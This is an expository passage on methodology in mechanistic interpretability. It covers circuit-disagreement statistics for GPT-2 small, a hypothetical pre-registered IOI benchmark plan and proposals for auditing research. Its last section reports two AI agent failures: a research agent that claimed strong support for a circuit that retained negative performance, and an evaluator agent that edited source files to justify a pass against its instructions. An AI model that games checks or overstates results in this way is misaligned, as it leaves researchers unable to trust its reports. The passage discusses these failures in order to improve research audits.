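No single choice explains the disagreement. Of the seven choices, the metric had the largest influence, but fixing it only reduced the disagreement rate from 73.2% to 59.4%. Circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, mattered much more. It was not one of the seven choices because the threshold rule determined it for each specification. With size removed from the statement, 27.1% of pairs of equal-sized circuits still differed (95% interval 25.5% to 28.6%), above the registered threshold.

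The results for each size show that this average combines two very different situations:

| Circuit size in edges | Statements | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% |

All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement. This agreement may mean very little, because a circuit with 15% or 31% of GPT-2 small's edges probably includes edges in every part of the model, so a statement about layers can't vary much. For circuits with up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed. The 27.1% figure therefore understates the disagreement about circuits small enough that a person might read them.

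Differences in circuit size also distort the study's most striking figure, a median edge overlap of 4% between circuits. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can have an overlap of at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Based on the counts in the table, the difference in size alone limits the overlap to 4% or less in 47% of all pairs. A median near 4% would therefore be likely even if the methods agreed well on which edges matter most.

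Circuit size also affected the test of a registered hypothesis, which predicted that the statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour, by at least 10 percentage points. Two circuits behaved differently on a prompt if one was right and the other wrong, which happened on 39.7% of prompts. The figure for the statements was 73.2%, a gap of 33 points, so the pooled data supported the hypothesis. Among circuits of equal size, however, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those. The pooled result came entirely from circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges. Size also affected the direction of a comparison with a null baseline.

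The author reported the pooled result because the plan required it, and the breakdown because the pooled result alone would mislead. A registered study should handle such a problem this way. The case also shows that registration prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis to suit the result, but does not ensure that the registered analysis is a good one.

### What the grid leaves open

More than half of the specifications (52.3%) produced no statement. Some metrics lost more specifications than others, so the remaining ones no longer form a balanced grid. One of the seven discovery objectives in the software's documentation did not run on the software's own standard task. As the plan required, the author counted these failures as discards instead of repairing them. But an analyst who got an error message would switch to another setting, and the grid doesn't record which one.

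The 73.2% figure also depends on weighting every combination equally. Real analysts tend to use defaults, so two of them would probably agree more often than two random specifications. The author calls the figure a lower bound because the software lacked at least one defensible option, optimal ablation. That doesn't follow, because including the missing specifications could have lowered the figure if most of them produced the most common statement.

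Nobody knows whether the result holds for other models or tasks. The author has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, with a grid of 924 cells instead of 1,320, three seeds instead of five, and criteria for what would count as a failure to replicate, but had not run it when the paper appeared. An independent registry would provide a more convincing time-stamp than a commit in the author's own public repository, because whoever makes a commit can set its date.

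The study sets a good example in other respects. A script recalculates every headline number from the raw results. The planned bootstrap proved unreliable for one group of results because some comparisons had only two to five specifications. The author published those results without intervals rather than devise a new method after seeing the numbers.

### Different circuits or different errors?

The grid study seems to contradict the finding of Bayat Makou and colleagues that circuits from different frequency bands have different edges but work alike. Its author makes this argument explicitly, based on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

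$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts should agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, which would give a kappa of 0. Across the grid, kappa averaged 0.015. The author concludes that the circuits can't be interchangeable.

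But Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that, in the four larger Pythia models, kappa was near zero for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Two circuits can therefore have a kappa near zero and still be interchangeable in their sense, meaning that a circuit keeps its accuracy on the other bands' prompts. A kappa near zero shows only that the two circuits make their errors on different prompts.

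Circuits from different bands agreed better than circuits from the same band, which is odd. This may be because the same-band circuits came from separate draws, each with its own test prompts. If the analysis matched prompts from different draws by their position in the list, agreement beyond chance would be impossible.

The designs differ in ways that matter more than the kappa values:

| | IOI grid | Frequency bands, four larger models |
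|---|---|---|
| What varied | Seven analytic choices | Word frequency and the sample of words |
| Circuit size | 10 to 10,000 edges | Similar within each model |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 51% to 95%, depending on size | About 80% to 98% |
| Typical edge overlap | 0.04 | 0.37 to 0.59 |
| Kappa | 0.015 | Near 0 within bands, 0.15 to 0.27 across bands |

The frequency study compared circuits that all performed the task. The grid includes many that did not, since 51% accuracy is about what guessing between two names would give. A circuit that guesses can't be interchangeable with one that works, so the grid's low kappa is weak evidence about whether the working circuits are interchangeable. At larger sizes, where accuracy reached 95%, kappa stayed below 0.05, but few errors were left to compare.

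Neither study settles whether different analytic choices lead to equivalent circuits. To find out, a researcher could select circuits from the grid that are the same size and have an accuracy above 90%, then compare their logit differences prompt by prompt. Logit differences contain more information than right and wrong answers, and they are available for every prompt even when the circuits make few errors.

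### A plan for a small benchmark

The following plan is for an invented benchmark that a small team could run. It asks whether EAP-IG and CEAP find better IOI circuits in GPT-2 small than plain EAP does. All three methods rank every edge, so each run yields circuits of any size. The prompts come in four strata:

| Stratum | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient first | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary |
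| Giver first | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary |
| Filler text | When Mary and John went to the store, it was raining. John gave an apple to | Mary |
| Letters | When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person Y gave an apple to Person | X |

In every stratum, the answer is the name or letter that occurs once, and the counterfactual changes a single token, the second mention of the giver. A difference between strata therefore can't come from a different rule or a different kind of contrast. The team then registers these decisions:

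1. Each stratum has 600 prompts for discovery and 200 for testing, each with its counterfactual. No name, letter or object occurs in both sets. The team publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file, which lets others check later that nobody changed it.
2. Before discovery, a program rejects any pair that does not align token by token or that GPT-2 small answers wrongly on either side, and generates a replacement. The team reports the number of rejections. If more than half of a stratum's candidates fail, the stratum leaves the primary score but stays in the report.
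3. Three methods, four strata and five seeds give 60 discovery runs. Each seed draws a bootstrap sample of the 600 prompts, and all three methods receive the same sample. EAP-IG and CEAP both use 20 steps, and every method uses the logit difference as its metric.
4. The team cuts each ranking at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the 32,491 edges, which gives circuits of 162, 325, 650, 1,625 and 3,249 edges.
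5. The primary score is the deviation, the circuit's average distance from the model relative to the model's average gain. The team tests each circuit on its own stratum, with edge-level resample ablation, and averages over the five sizes and the four strata. Lower is better.
6. The team repeats every test with mean ablation and publishes the results separately. They don't affect the decision, but if the difference between two methods changes sign, the report must describe the finding as dependent on the ablation.
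7. A run that crashes restarts once with the same seed. If it crashes again, it receives the score of an empty circuit. The team discards no runs.
8. For each pair of methods, the decision depends on the confidence interval described below. If it excludes zero, one method is better. If it lies wholly between −0.10 and 0.10, any difference is too small to matter in practice. Both can be true at once, and if neither is, the comparison is unresolved.
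9. The secondary hypothesis is that circuits from the recipient-first stratum have a higher deviation on letters than the letters stratum's own circuits do. The team tests it for EAP-IG at 1% of the edges.
10. Any other analysis appears under the heading "exploratory".

The plan also fixes two positive controls. In the first, each method runs on MIB's trained model with a known IOI circuit and must reach an AUROC of 0.60. Plain EAP and EAP-IG have already scored above 0.70 there, so a score below 0.60 would suggest a bug. If the team finds no bug, it keeps the method in the benchmark and reports the failure. The second control checks the score itself. The team replaces a random fifth of the edges in each 325-edge circuit, and the deviation should rise in at least 54 of the 60 cases.

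For the negative control, the team builds 100 random circuits for every size and stratum, each made of connected paths and with the same number of edges in each layer as the circuit under test. A method's circuit must beat at least 95 of them to count as a result at that size. The team also tests circuits found on the year-span task, which should do worse on IOI than IOI circuits of the same size.

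The confidence interval combines the uncertainty from the discovery samples with that from the test prompts:

$$\bar D \pm \sqrt{h_s^2+h_p^2}, \qquad h_s = 3.96\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt 5}$$

$\bar D$ is the average difference between the two methods, $s_D$ is the standard deviation of that difference over the five seeds, and $h_p$ is the half-width of a paired bootstrap interval over the test prompts. The factor is 3.96 instead of the usual 1.96 because five seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and because each of the three comparisons between methods may use only a third of the permitted 5% error. Dividing the error this way also makes the bootstrap interval a 98.3% interval.

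A team should calculate the likely width of the interval before registering. Suppose the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.05 between discovery samples within a stratum and 0.253 between test prompts, as in the earlier examples. Averaging over four strata reduces the first figure to 0.025, and there are 800 test prompts in total. Then $h_s$ is 0.044, $h_p$ is 0.021 and the interval is ±0.049. The benchmark can detect a difference of 0.10 but will usually miss one of 0.03. Twenty seeds would narrow the interval to ±0.026 but require 240 runs instead of 60. A team that can't do that many runs will at least know in advance which differences are too small for its benchmark to detect reliably.

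This small study needs a long plan because it produces so many scores to choose from. Its 60 runs yield 300 circuits, and testing each on four strata with two ablations gives 2,400 scores. Only 300 of these enter the primary comparison, and without the plan a reader couldn't know whether the team had picked them for their results.

Running the whole pipeline once on practice prompts before registering is worthwhile because it would reveal any method that doesn't run and give a first estimate of the standard deviations. The practice prompts must not appear in the benchmark, and the plan should mention the trial run.

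Something will still go wrong, so the team keeps a log of deviations. Two invented entries show what it should record:

| Date | Change | Had anyone seen scores? | What the team reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | CEAP ran out of memory with seed 4, so the team halved the batch size | No | The completed run |
| 9 March | Twelve test prompts contained a misspelt object, so the team removed them | Yes, for EAP | Results with and without the twelve prompts |

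The third column matters most because it shows whether anyone could have made the change in response to the scores. If nobody could have, the change is harmless. The second entry doesn't rule this out, so readers have a reason to check both versions.

### Auditing the finished work

A plan helps only if somebody compares it with what the researchers did. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field needs a standard way to do this. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the two impossible to compare.

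One proposal is a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism at any time, and develop guidelines from these discussions. The proposal also includes tools that trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it, so that a flaw in one experiment would flag every claim that depends on it. The platform does not exist yet, and its proposers acknowledge that it would need many active users.

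Their ten steps for auditing an activation-patching study are more immediately useful. The auditor defines the behaviour and hypotheses, collects the code and prompts, checks the prompts for relevance and leakage, tests that the counterfactuals change the model's behaviour, and confirms that the metric and the patched components fit the claim. She then measures the model on both kinds of prompt before any patching. These steps can all be done before circuit discovery begins, so a benchmark team could ask an outsider to do them when the plan is ready. Only the last three steps need results: reproducing some of the results, varying the settings and reviewing the interpretation.

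Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The original researchers measured how patching changed the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors recalculate the results using the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", and find that several components that had looked important have little or no effect. They reject the central claim and ask for a new study with pre-registered metrics. The request is sensible, but the auditors also chose their metric after seeing the results. An auditor who can choose any metric could make many sound studies fail, so audits also need a protocol fixed in advance.

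Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check whether an explanation of a circuit gives evidence of sufficiency, necessity, stability across seeds and similar properties. In a test on a toy IOI explanation, the tool flagged the failure to try several initialisations or explore ties during pruning. Such a tool can find gaps in an explanation, but it can't determine whether the explanation is true.

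That requires running the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator based on the coding agent Claude Code. It compares a project's plan with its code, reruns the experiments and tests whether the findings extend to new data or models. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects. An AI research agent produced 20 of these, ten replications and ten open-ended studies, and people wrote the other ten repositories.

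More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and the code did not match the plan in 23% of them. In one replication of the IOI study, the research agent concluded that the evidence strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, the code calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples, and the report did not mention this. The evaluator used the full dataset, as the instructions required, and got 0.72 instead of 0.66. The error happened to make the circuit look worse, but a reader of the report could not have found it even if it had made the circuit look better.

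These failure rates are probably somewhat too high, because Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. The evaluator agreed with human judges on more than 80% of the checks, compared with about 45% for versions that could read the material but not run the code. It found 67 of the 87 problems the judges identified and 51 they missed. However, the three judges were on the research team, and each project had only one judge.

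In early tests, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. A benchmark team that uses such a tool should give it a read-only copy of the code and have a person confirm the failures it reports.

The value of comparing plan and code depends on how reliable the plan is. For the repositories written by people, Bai and colleagues usually had no separate plan, so they took the goals and methods from the finished paper. If the researchers had changed their metric halfway through, the paper would describe the new one, and the code would match it. Comparing the code with a time-stamped plan would reveal the change.
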